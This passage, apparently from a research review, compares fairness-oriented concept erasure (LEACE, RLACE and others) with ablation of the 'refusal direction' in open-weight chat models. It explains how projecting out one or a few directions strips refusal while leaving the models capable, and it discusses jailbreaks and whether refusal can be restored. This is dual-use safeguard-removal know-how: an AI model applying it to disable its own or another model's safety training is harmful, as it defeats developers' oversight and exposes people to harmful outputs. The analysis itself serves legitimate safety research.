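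Ravfogel and colleagues give a counterexample with one cluster in each quadrant of the plane, where diagonally opposite clusters share a label. A four-class softmax can predict the quadrant, which determines the label. They also prove that the same approach works whenever linear boundaries can divide the space into regions that each contain a single label.

Leakage is provably limited when the main task has only two classes. Thresholding a linear score and then thresholding the result is equivalent to using a single thresholded linear classifier, so if the representation is guarded against such classifiers, the second step can recover nothing new. Guardedness against thresholded classifiers is a stricter condition than ordinary linear guardedness, and the toy model fails it. A classifier that uses the threshold at 2 and always reports 75% confidence has a log loss of 0.562, better than the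 0.693 of a constant guess.

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran the experiment on BERT representations of biographies. They removed gender information with RLACE, which trains a projection against a linear adversary, until linear classifiers could predict gender at most two points better than always guessing the larger class. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart then leaked little about gender. But when they trained both stages together to leak as much as possible, a softmax with four to eight classes recovered gender almost perfectly. Those classes no longer stood for professions, so the experiment proves that leaking classifiers exist but doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

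A result in *LEACE* suggests that ordinary training can undo some of the benefit of erasure. Erasing gender reduced the average gap between men and women in a profession classifier's accuracy from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations, without training it to detect gender, raised its overall accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158.

The proved limit covers only a two-way decision, under the stricter condition. A chat model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so an attacker cannot rely on that limit to keep the output layer from using harmfulness information.

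### Differences beyond the average

Once the averages match, the most obvious remaining difference between the classes is their spread. In the toy model, the second coordinate has a variance of 1 for harmless requests and 9 for harmful ones. Avitan and colleagues identify spread as one of the differences that nonlinear probes use after LEACE, and MANCE++ includes a step to reduce it.

In the toy model, matching the variance as well would erase the label completely, but only because each class has two points. Shrinking the harmful points from −3 and 3 to −1 and 1 puts them exactly on top of the harmless ones. Suppose instead that harmless requests are at −1 or 1, while harmful ones are at −2 and 2 one time in eight each, and otherwise at 0. Both classes then have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, but still no point in common.

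Real data has such higher-order differences too. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) notes that two classes of images usually differ in their averages, their covariances and their correlations among three or more pixels, and that the third kind of difference matters for how well neural networks perform. It is also hard to measure. Avitan and colleagues considered their roughly 7,000 examples too few for stable estimates, so they did not try to remove it by formula and left it to the neural networks in the rest of their method.

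Matching covariances can even backfire. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) measured how easily neural networks learned to classify images after different kinds of erasure. LEACE made the classes harder to learn for every network and dataset in the study. For simple feedforward networks, an eraser that also equalised covariances usually made the classes even harder to learn. In some cases, though, the edit introduced higher-order information about the class, and the networks learned to use it. This happened even with two- and three-layer MLPs on one dataset. An approximate version, which ran LEACE and then deleted the directions where the class variances differed most, usually slowed learning less than LEACE alone. MANCE++ includes a similar deletion, so its good results may come more from the neural networks it applies afterwards.

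An attacker who matches covariances as well as averages can defeat fitted classifiers that use squares and products of coordinates, but a deeper network may still detect harmfulness from the remaining information.

### New requests and later layers

The equivalence is exact for the distribution used to compute the averages, which in practice is a finite set of examples. He and colleagues stress that the guarantee does not automatically extend to unseen data. For example, an eraser fitted to the toy model deletes only the first coordinate. If new harmful requests arrive at (4, 2) and (4, 6), the eraser moves them to (0, 2) and (0, 6), and a threshold at 1.5 on the second coordinate separates them perfectly from the harmless ones. He and colleagues also prove that guarding an attribute overall can conflict with guarding it within each class of the main task.

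A linear probe trained on the data used to fit an eraser will score at chance by construction, so He and colleagues do not treat that result as evidence about leakage on new data. A probe on fresh examples is more informative, but it only shows whether that kind of probe can recover the erased information.

The guarantee holds for the harmful and harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction, but an attacker has to test whether it holds for other kinds of harmful request.

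The guarantee also applies to only one layer at a time, because the next layer can turn nonlinear information back into linear information. Suppose the next layer of the toy model contains an MLP with two units. One outputs x₂ when x₂ is positive, the other outputs −x₂ when x₂ is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise, so their sum is the absolute value of x₂. If the layer adds this sum to the first coordinate, the harmless points move to (1, −1) and (1, 1) and the harmful ones to (3, −3) and (3, 3). The class averages differ again, and a linear classifier separates the points perfectly.

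Editing one layer also changes the input to every later layer. *LEACE* warns that erasers fitted separately to each layer of the original model may therefore fail when applied together. It instead fits and applies the first eraser, runs the edited representations through the next layer, fits a new eraser there, and so on.

An attacker who edits one layer can therefore control what information is linearly readable at that layer, but not what later layers can reconstruct from its activations.

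### Full independence

Making the edited representation fully independent of the label would close all these gaps. Information theory measures how much information that would remove. The four toy requests are equally likely, so identifying one takes two bits, or two yes-or-no answers: one for whether the request is harmful, and one for which request of that class it is. After the linear edit, the second coordinate is −3, −1, 1 or 3, so it still identifies every request. The edit removed no information, because the deleted coordinate only repeated what the other one already revealed.

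*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the maximum information that perfect erasure can keep. H(x | y) is the uncertainty about the original representation x that remains once the label y is known. A representation independent of the label can carry at most H(x | y) bits about x, which is one bit in the toy model. If a representation carries more, it must reveal at least that many extra bits about the label. The linear edit kept two bits, so it had to reveal at least one, which is the entire label. The proofs assume that representations take finitely many values and that no two classes share a value.

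Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which an eraser reaches this ceiling. They assume that a representation x is a function f(u, y), where y is the property to erase and u is everything else. An encoder turns x into an erased representation t, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from t and the label y. They prove that if the decoder always succeeds and t is independent of y, then t retains all the information in u, and no other representation computed from x and independent of y can retain more.

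The proof is short. When t is a function of x and independent of y, the information it carries about x is

I(x; t) = H(x | y) − H(x | t, y)

The last term is the uncertainty about x that remains given t and the label. It can't be negative, so the maximum is H(x | y), which perfect reconstruction reaches by making this term zero.

In the toy model, t is the sign of the second coordinate. Each class has one positive and one negative point, so you can't predict harmfulness from the sign. The decoder can still rebuild the point exactly from the sign and the label. A positive sign means (0, 1) if the request is harmless and (4, 3) if it is harmful.

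The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The property is independent of everything else worth keeping.
- Different combinations of u and y always produce different representations.
- The information-theoretic results are for discrete data, while neural representations are continuous.
- Reconstruction and independence hold exactly over the whole population. The theorem does not show that training will reach that point.

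The first assumption is the hardest to accept for harmfulness, since some topics attract many more harmful requests than others. In Simai and colleagues' data on toxic prompts, topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%, so no eraser could have hidden toxicity completely while keeping the topic intact. They also simulated violations of the assumption by making the property depend increasingly on one of three hidden factors. A nonlinear probe for the property stayed at chance throughout. As the dependence grew, the eraser removed more information about that factor but kept the other two almost perfectly, so a small violation caused only a small loss of information.

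On BERT representations of biographies, their method reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, against 53.7% for always guessing the larger class, while occupation accuracy stayed at about 74%. With Obliviator, occupation accuracy was at most 61% at a similar level of erasure. These results are the best of five training runs, but the probe was stronger than usual, with five hidden layers and three restarts.

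An invertible edit can never make a representation independent of a property that the original reveals, because anyone who knows the formula can reverse the edit. Simai and colleagues tested this with an edit that matches the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic prompts. New probes detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy from the edited representations and 84.9% after the researchers reversed the edit, compared with 86.8% from the original representations.

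If an attacker made a model's activations fully independent of harmfulness, nothing that reads only those activations could restore refusal. However, projecting out a refusal direction does not generally make them independent, and a separate classifier could still read the text of the request.

### Why samples cannot easily certify independence

To certify that an attribute is gone, a data owner needs a limit on how accurate the best possible classifier can be. Training classifiers shows only what those classifiers can do. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) describes the best classifier, which picks the class that makes each representation more likely. If its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, is B, then no classifier's rate of positive decisions can differ between the classes by more than 2B − 1. In the toy model, B is 1 after the linear edit, so the limit is 1 and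 rules nothing out. If the representation keeps only the sign, B is ½ and the limit is zero.

Calculating B requires the probability of every representation under each class, which is intractable for a neural encoder. A trained network can stand in for the ideal classifier, but if it is weaker, as it may be, the calculated limit is too low. Jovanović and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only a small number of representations. A decision tree assigns each person to one of k cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. The data owner can count the members of each class in each cell and add a margin for sampling error to get a limit that holds with high probability for every classifier. This works for tables of personal data, but a language model restricted to a few possible activations would lose most of its abilities.

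Statistical tests of independence don't require training a classifier, but they can only detect dependence and can't rule it out. Simai and colleagues tested whether erased representations of tweets were independent of dialect. They used a kernel-based measure that is zero only under full independence, compared the real labels with shuffled ones, and repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never rejected independence, so a researcher with only that much data could easily have concluded that the dialect information was gone. With 2,000 tweets it rejected independence in 4 samples, and with 5,000 in 13. If the representations had really been independent, about one rejection in 20 would have been expected at any size.

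Different probes gave different results on the same representations. A four-layer MLP predicted dialect with 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50.1% share of the larger class, but a method that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours reached 57.3%.

Penalties used in training have a similar weakness. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) explains that its kernel penalty uses smooth functions to detect dependence. If the encoder has already learned an overly complex representation, those functions may no longer constrain it well, which makes erasure less effective.

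*LEACE* notes that, in an extreme case, a representation could contain an attribute in encrypted form. The representation and the attribute would be fully dependent, yet under standard cryptographic assumptions no practical classifier could recover the attribute. Nobody has suggested that language models encrypt harmfulness, but an attacker who sees every probe fail on edited activations has learned only that those probes don't work, and a defender may still find a classifier that does.

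## The case that a linear edit is enough to remove refusal

Only a model's later layers determine whether it refuses, so an attacker just has to remove the harmfulness information that those layers use. Their weights were fixed in training and can't adapt to the edit unless someone retrains the model. The edit can therefore succeed even if it leaves plenty of harmfulness information that a defender could train a classifier to detect. In the fairness setting, by contrast, a vendor can respond to erasure by training a new classifier on whatever information remains.

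Suppose the model in the four-request toy example refuses a request whenever its first coordinate is above 2. Before the edit, it refuses the harmful requests at (4, −3) and (4, 3) and answers the harmless ones. Projecting out the mean difference sets the first coordinate to zero for every request, so the model answers all four. A new classifier could still separate the classes perfectly by the absolute value of the second coordinate, but no part of this model does that.

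This argument holds only if real models read harmfulness along one direction, or a few. The architecture gives some reason to expect this, because attention and MLP steps both start by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. A model can use a nonlinear trace, such as the size of the second coordinate, only if it has learned a combination of units that computes it. Training probably puts little pressure on a model to learn such a combination if a single weighted sum already works. *LEACE* cites interpretability research that usefully describes networks as encoding features in linear subspaces, and suggests that erasing a concept from a deep network may not require nonlinear methods.

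### Removing and adding one direction

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose one mean-difference direction between harmful and harmless requests. They removed this direction while the model processed harmful requests to see whether refusal depends on it, and added it during harmless requests to see whether it is enough to cause refusal.

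Removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. In Llama-3 8B, removal cut the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated safe from 97% to 15%. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

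The researchers used two measures because counting refusal phrases can mislead. When they asked an edited Llama-3 70B to prove that the Earth is flat, it used no refusal phrase but explained that the Earth is round. An edited Qwen 72B opened with a stock refusal and then gave harmful content.

The edit barely changed most test scores. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8. The largest drop was 6.3 points, for Qwen 7B on school mathematics problems. Only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points.

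One result fits the single-direction account less well. Llama-2 models come with default safety instructions from the developer. With those instructions, the edited 70B version complied with only 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 62.9% without them. Edited Qwen models complied with more than 75% even with Llama-2's instructions, so the wording alone doesn't explain the difference. This suggests that Llama-2 can refuse through a mechanism that the edit doesn't remove. A defender still can't rely on these instructions, because whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its instructions.

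Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They don't claim to know what the direction represents, and suggest that it could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. The direction also seems to predate refusal training. In four base models, the text predictors that developers turn into chat models, activations for harmful requests already pointed along the chat model's refusal direction much more than those for harmless requests did. But in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found only a weak precursor. The base model's own harmful-versus-harmless direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the later refusal direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

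Reblitz-Richardson also found that activations in OLMo-3 vary less along the refusal direction than along at least 90% of comparable random directions. If the same is true of other models, it may help explain why the edit does so little damage, because a direction with little variation can carry less other information.

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models became common.

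### The same projection as in gender debiasing

The edit is x' = x − (x·r)r, the same projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to word vectors in 2016. The direction r comes from the difference between two class averages, as in Haghighatkhah and colleagues' version for gender.

A word vector stays fixed after it is edited, but a transformer keeps adding to its residual stream, so a later layer could write the deleted component back. The refusal edit prevents this by removing r from the output of every layer. In the previous section's example, an MLP measured the size of the second coordinate and added it to the first. Projecting at every layer would also delete that rebuilt signal, but not one that the MLP wrote along another direction.

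Gonen and Goldberg found that words that shared a stereotype stayed close together after the 2016 edit. Harmful requests probably also stay close together after a refusal edit, but that is a problem for an attacker only if the model refuses based on those similarities.

### Where to put the deleted component

Projection sets the component along r to zero, but zero may be a value that the model never normally sees. Suppose harmless requests average 10 along r and harmful ones average 14. Projection moves both groups to 0, far from either. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, instead move every request to the harmless average:

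x' = x − (x·r)r + (m·r)r

Here m is the average representation of harmless requests and r has length one. In the example, every request ends up at 10. The edit adds a constant, so it is strictly affine rather than linear.

The correction mattered most in a recurrent network, a non-transformer model that reads text by updating a running state. Plain projection made this model produce nonsense, but the corrected edit stopped it from refusing and kept its output coherent. Across the ten models tested, the method controlled refusal more consistently than simply adding or subtracting the direction, though still imperfectly.

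*LEACE* includes a similar constant, or bias term:

b = μ − Pμ

where μ is the average of all the data and P is the matrix that does the erasing. This puts back whatever the erasure took away from the overall average, so the average doesn't move. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common and r is uncorrelated with every other direction, LEACE sends every request in the example to 12, halfway between the groups.

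If every request has the same value, a new linear classifier can't use that value to tell requests apart, whether it is 0, 10 or 12. But a fixed reader keeps its old threshold, so the choice of value can change its output. LEACE minimises how far the data moves, which is a sensible aim for a data owner but could leave harmless requests looking partly harmful to a fixed reader. That may be one reason LEACE didn't improve control over refusal, and often made it worse, in preliminary experiments by Marshall and colleagues.

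### Erasing parts of speech from every layer

*LEACE* also tests how much language models rely on linear features in general. The researchers used concept scrubbing, the layer-by-layer erasure described in the previous section, to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from seven language models. They then measured how well the models still predicted text. The table gives the prediction error for four of them in bits per byte, where lower is better.

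| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | Parts of speech removed by LEACE | Parts of speech removed by SAL | Predicting from token frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the part-of-speech directions more than doubled the error, while removing the same number of random directions barely changed it. Linear erasure usually leaves nonlinear traces of a concept, and if it did here, the models couldn't use them well enough to make up for the loss. This is good evidence that models depend on linearly encoded features.

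The size of the effect is harder to interpret. SAL, an earlier method, also removes all the linear information, but it doesn't correct for correlations between features and has no bias term. It did far more damage than LEACE, so much of its effect must come from something other than losing parts of speech. The same may be true of LEACE to a lesser degree. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a guess based only on how common each token is, which suggests that the edit damaged more than the model's handling of grammar.

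Parts of speech matter in nearly every sentence, whereas refusal is a narrow behaviour. *LEACE* calls for tests that target narrower concepts and measure what the model does, and the refusal experiments are close to such tests.

### How many directions carry refusal

If refusal used several separate signals, removing one direction might not be enough. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such signals by optimising directions for their effect on the model's answers instead of averaging activations. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal to some degree. A cone is the set of all directions you can make by adding non-negative amounts of a few perpendicular ones. In cones with more dimensions, more of the directions had only a weak effect.

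Perpendicular directions needn't act independently. Removing v from a representation leaves its component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged:

r·(x − (x·v)v) = r·x, because r·v = 0

This holds only at the layer of the edit. The next layer computes its output from the changed representation, and that output may have a different component along r. The researchers found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

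They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed. Each new one suppressed refusal less than the one before, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together suppressed refusal better than removing the mean-difference direction alone.

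A simple model fits both this result and the apparently conflicting one from Arditi and colleagues. Suppose a chat model refuses when the sum of several signals passes a threshold. Removing either one large signal or several smaller ones can then prevent refusal. If the signals were redundant, as a defender would prefer, each would be sufficient to cause refusal without the others, and removing one direction would have achieved little. Wollschläger and colleagues also caution that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

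### Different directions, similar effects

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm, such as a missing detail or a task they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a statement that the model is not human.

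Removing the directions gave different results. The researchers removed each direction separately, as well as one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds. After each removal, they measured how many requests the model had rightly refused before but now answered.

| Model | Removing one kind's direction | Removing the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
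| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

The contrast is partly geometric. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, pushing a representation along one also moves it half as far along the other, so a hard enough push will trigger either kind of refusal. But if a representation lies entirely along the second direction, projecting out the first removes only 0.5² = 25% of its component there. Triggering refusal by adding a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction, and removing it is a more informative test.

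The low figures for single directions are hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where removing a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of other kinds of refusal. Both experiments suggest that the kinds of refusal share a component but aren't identical. Joad and colleagues found the same pattern using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, while others appeared in only one or two. Arditi and colleagues averaged over many kinds of harmful request, which may be why their direction captured enough of the shared component to remove refusal.

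In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) describe the mean-difference direction as a mixture of components that also affect how a model refuses. They added the harmful-request direction while Gemma 2 9B was declining questions about itself, such as what its hidden instructions were. The model still declined most of them, but words about danger and harm in its replies rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced at most 2.16. The experiment used only ten questions, though the shift appeared in all of them.

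In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (October 2026) test how many dimensions are enough to control refusal. They call a behaviour *t*-dimensional if control over it improves as you use more directions, up to *t*, and then levels off. Control means both causing the behaviour by adding directions and suppressing it by removing them, while the text stays coherent. For refusals that safety training produces, one dimension was enough in both models they tested. When they told a model to refuse every request, even five dimensions did not reliably capture the refusal.

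This resembles the Llama-2 result, where standing instructions kept an edited model refusing. A model seems able to refuse in ways that depend little on the direction its safety training relies on. An attacker can mostly ignore these, because the harmful requests that matter are the ones the model learned to refuse in safety training.

Refusal may be low-dimensional because of how models are trained to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares the activation changes that training on refusals would cause with the activation differences between refused and harmless requests, and finds that both lie largely along the same axis. If training is the cause, removing one direction is enough to remove refusal from models trained with the methods used so far, but other methods could produce a more complicated structure.

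### Causal and representational linearity

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) distinguishes two claims that much of this debate conflates. A behaviour is causally linear if removing one direction changes it substantially, and representationally linear if one direction summarises well how the model represents it. An attacker needs only causal linearity, and most of the evidence for multiple directions concerns representational linearity.

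In Llama-3.1 8B, refusal of harmful requests passed both tests. Removing one direction reduced it from 65% to 20%, and one direction captured 79.7% of the variation among refusal directions computed for different tasks. The researchers report that over-refusal failed both tests. Its directions varied with the task, such as translation or judging sentiment, and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the harmful-request direction.

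Their verdict that the causal test for over-refusal failed is debatable. Removing the harmful-request direction cut over-refusal from 55% to 25%, a large drop. They count this as a failure because the edit removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones, but that shows the edit is unselective, not that it is ineffective. Losing both kinds of refusal is no drawback for an attacker.

The remaining 20% is a more serious problem for the view that one direction is enough. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026) argues that matching the whole distribution of harmful activations to that of harmless ones can remove refusals that remain when only the averages are matched.

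### What the fairness record predicts

Fairness researchers counted erasure as a failure if a new classifier could still detect gender afterward. Their experiments also show that a classifier can stop using gender while the information remains in the representations. In the biographies experiment in *LEACE*, erasure more than halved the profession classifier's accuracy gap between men and women. Refitting the classifier on the same erased representations brought back about two thirds of the gap that erasure had removed, so that increase came entirely from the change in the classifier.

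This research therefore predicts that a model can stop refusing entirely even if an edit leaves some of the relevant information in place. Llama-3 8B comes close, with a 1% refusal rate after the edit, and it would not be surprising if a strong probe could still detect harmful requests in the edited model. But the prediction applies only while the part of the model that reads this information stays unchanged.

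## The case that refusal can be restored from what the edit leaves

In most fairness experiments, researchers erased gender or race, trained a new classifier on the result, and usually recovered the attribute. Recovery is a problem for a data owner who wants the attribute hidden, but it is what a defender of refusal hopes for. If a linear edit deletes the signal that triggers refusal but leaves information about harmfulness in place, a newly trained component could learn to trigger refusal from that information.

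Restoring refusal this way requires information about harmfulness to survive the edit, and someone to train a reader to detect it and then use that reader. The evidence that the information survives is fairly good, but it is less clear who would train and use the reader.

### Moral knowledge before and after the edit

Reblitz-Richardson gives the most detailed account of an edit that removes refusal but leaves knowledge in place. The study covers four open-weight chat models: OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, which reasons in text before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson measured moral knowledge with three mean-difference directions between morally loaded and neutral texts, one each from datasets of short stories about moral choices, fables and everyday statements. These directions span a moral subspace.

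OLMo-3's developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training, so Reblitz-Richardson could follow the model's moral subspace through 25 of them. At step 1,000 of pretraining, the subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its fully pretrained form, and this rose to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning on demonstrations then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it there.

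Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3 learned about morality in pretraining and acquired its refusal signal largely afterwards, which would explain why an edit can remove one without the other. The refusal direction is only weakly similar (0.155) to the base model's harmful-versus-harmless direction, although random directions with matching variance seldom exceeded 0.070. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the base model's direction settled into its final form, but its similarity to the eventual refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

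*SafeEvo* (2026) complicates this conclusion. It reports that base models have working refusal circuits, sets of components that together produce refusal, before any safety training. Fine-tuning the Llama-3 8B base model to refuse changed its circuit gradually, and after several steps the overlap with the original was still about 0.60, where 1 means identical. Both results could be true if the same components write their output along a new direction. In that case, an edit that deletes the direction may leave more of the components that produce refusal than the figure of 0.155 suggests.

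Reblitz-Richardson then projected the refusal direction out of the weights of three of the models.

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests, before and after | Accuracy on moral judgements, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90.0% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

Probes for moral content scored 100% on all three models before and after the edit. In GPT-OSS, no single direction removed refusal, and the best candidate that left the text coherent reversed only 4% of refusals.

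A perfect probe score probably can't rule out moderate damage to moral content, because probes also scored 100% at all 25 checkpoints of OLMo-3, while the moral subspace was still forming and then rotating. Llama's probe score also stayed the same after the edit, although its accuracy on moral judgements fell by almost 15 points. Removing random directions of the same size left that accuracy at about 75%. At half strength, the edit lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points without reducing refusal.

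### What refusal depended on

Moral content also differs from harmfulness. To find out which information drives refusal, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied parts of one request's activations into the other's. He then measured how much of the effect of a full swap each part reproduced.

In OLMo-3, copying the 16 leading dimensions of moral content reproduced 66% of the effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal, so about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside those dimensions. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal.

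This full causal test covers one model, with 42 pairs of requests for refusal. The confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. Smaller versions of the test served as consistency checks on Llama and Qwen. In Llama, refusal depended on moral content about as much as judgement did (85% and 79%), and the result for Qwen was inconclusive. The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational.

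The OLMo-3 result suggests that a defender could rebuild refusal from the large amount of moral knowledge that the original mechanism didn't use. But the original mostly depended on something else, and a probe for moral content can't show whether that survived the edit. A model whose refusal was rebuilt on moral judgement might also refuse different requests than it did originally.

### Harmfulness in models that have stopped refusing

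*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* measures harmfulness separately from refusal. It scores each request by whether the model's representation at the last token of the user's instruction is closer to those of refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed these scores. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness score high.

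The researchers turned the score into a classifier called Latent Guard. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that, on harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, Latent Guard was 75% accurate using Qwen2's representations, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. The advantage was not always this large, and the researchers describe Latent Guard as comparable or better across the jailbreak methods they tried.

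They also found that harmfulness directions may differ across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This may partly explain why refusal is easier to remove than harmfulness, since one edit can delete a shared signal but would miss much of a signal that varies by category.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found this separation in five model families, and looked at what happens once a model starts to answer. Some jailbreaks kept the harmfulness signal low while the model processed the prompt, but the signal returned as the model wrote the harmful answer. A guard that monitors the answer could therefore catch cases that a check on the prompt would miss.

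Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned models so that harmful requests would activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. Afterwards, jailbreaks succeeded less than a quarter as often. This suggests that training can reconnect harmfulness information to refusal, but the training also included examples of refusals, which probably account for some of the improvement. The models started with their weights intact, and the attackers could change only the prompts.

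A linear edit could damage the harmfulness signal more than fine-tuning or a jailbreak does, because projecting out the refusal direction also deletes any part of the signal that lies along that direction. In Llama-3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions far apart only in later layers and closely aligned in the middle ones, where the edit could therefore remove a substantial part of the signal.

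The erasure literature has more direct evidence that some information survives. After linear erasure, Avitan and colleagues' MLP could still identify unsafe responses with 73.2% accuracy, though a guard with that accuracy would make many mistakes.

### A fixed reader and a retrained one

Information that survives erasure has no effect on behaviour until something downstream uses it. In the biographies experiment in *LEACE*, with the original classifier, erasure cut the gap between men and women in profession classification from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. It also reduced the correlation between each profession's gap and its proportion of women from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier widened the gap again to 0.158.

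Refitting a linear classifier after linear erasure could widen the gap because erasure gives men and women the same average representation overall, but not within each profession. Suppose 10% of the women and 2% of the men in a dataset are nurses. A perfect score, 1 for every nurse and 0 for everyone else, would average 0.10 for women and 0.02 for men. After erasure, any linear score must have the same average for both, so it has to treat men and women differently among the nurses, among everyone else, or both. Some of the gap after refitting may therefore be a side effect of erasure rather than a sign of recovered gender information.

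In a chat model, the later layers correspond to the original classifier. Deploying the model does not retrain them, so the information that survives the edit cannot restore refusal on its own.

Not all retraining will restore refusal, and a reader that does so has to come from someone who wants the model to refuse. Refitting the profession classifier could widen the gap because gender is correlated with profession, so training the classifier to predict profession rewards it for using gender. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward refusal in this way and can weaken it considerably. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on only 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

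### Who would restore refusal

A company that hosts a model can, without repairing it, train a classifier on its activations and block a request or cut off an answer when the classifier detects harm. A separate classifier could instead work from the text of the request, so blocking doesn't strictly require the information that survives in the model after the edit. But the model has already computed the activations, and they may reveal harm that a separate classifier misses, as with Latent Guard on persuasive requests.

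Someone who holds the weights could instead retrain the edited model to refuse. But that person is most likely the attacker who edited it, who has no reason to retrain it or install a classifier and can delete any classifier the developer released with the weights. So neither method can protect private copies of open-weight models from the people who edit them.

A company that hosts models uploaded by others could still restore refusal in an edited model, but running the original is usually simpler. Restoring refusal is worthwhile only if the edited model has something the original lacks, for example because someone trained it for a specialised task after the edit.

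### Attempts to bring refusal back

The parts of a model that read the refusal direction can keep working even when their input is removed. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) disabled a small set of connections that feed this direction. The average log-odds of refusal on 64 harmful prompts fell from 4.943 to −9.734, where zero means that refusing and complying are equally likely. Restoring the original component along the refusal direction at one layer raised the average to 4.099, recovering 94.2% of the loss. However, that component came from the undamaged model, so the experiment restored refusal using what the intervention had removed, not what it had left.

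Guo and colleagues restored refusal in models that had lost it through fine-tuning on harmless examples. Ten safety examples were enough to reduce unsafe answers to zero in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough in models fine-tuned on 5,000. They conclude that the models still represented harmfulness and had lost only the link from it to refusal. Recovery from so few examples supports that conclusion but can't prove it, because Rosati and colleagues constructed a case where one update recovers an ability from a representation with no information about it.

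Two of their other results are less informative than they appear. Copying the final-layer state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing, but hardly any computation follows the final layer, so this is nearly the same as copying the answer itself. Starting every answer with a fixed apology reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another, but an answer that opens with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal whether or not the model has recognised any harm.

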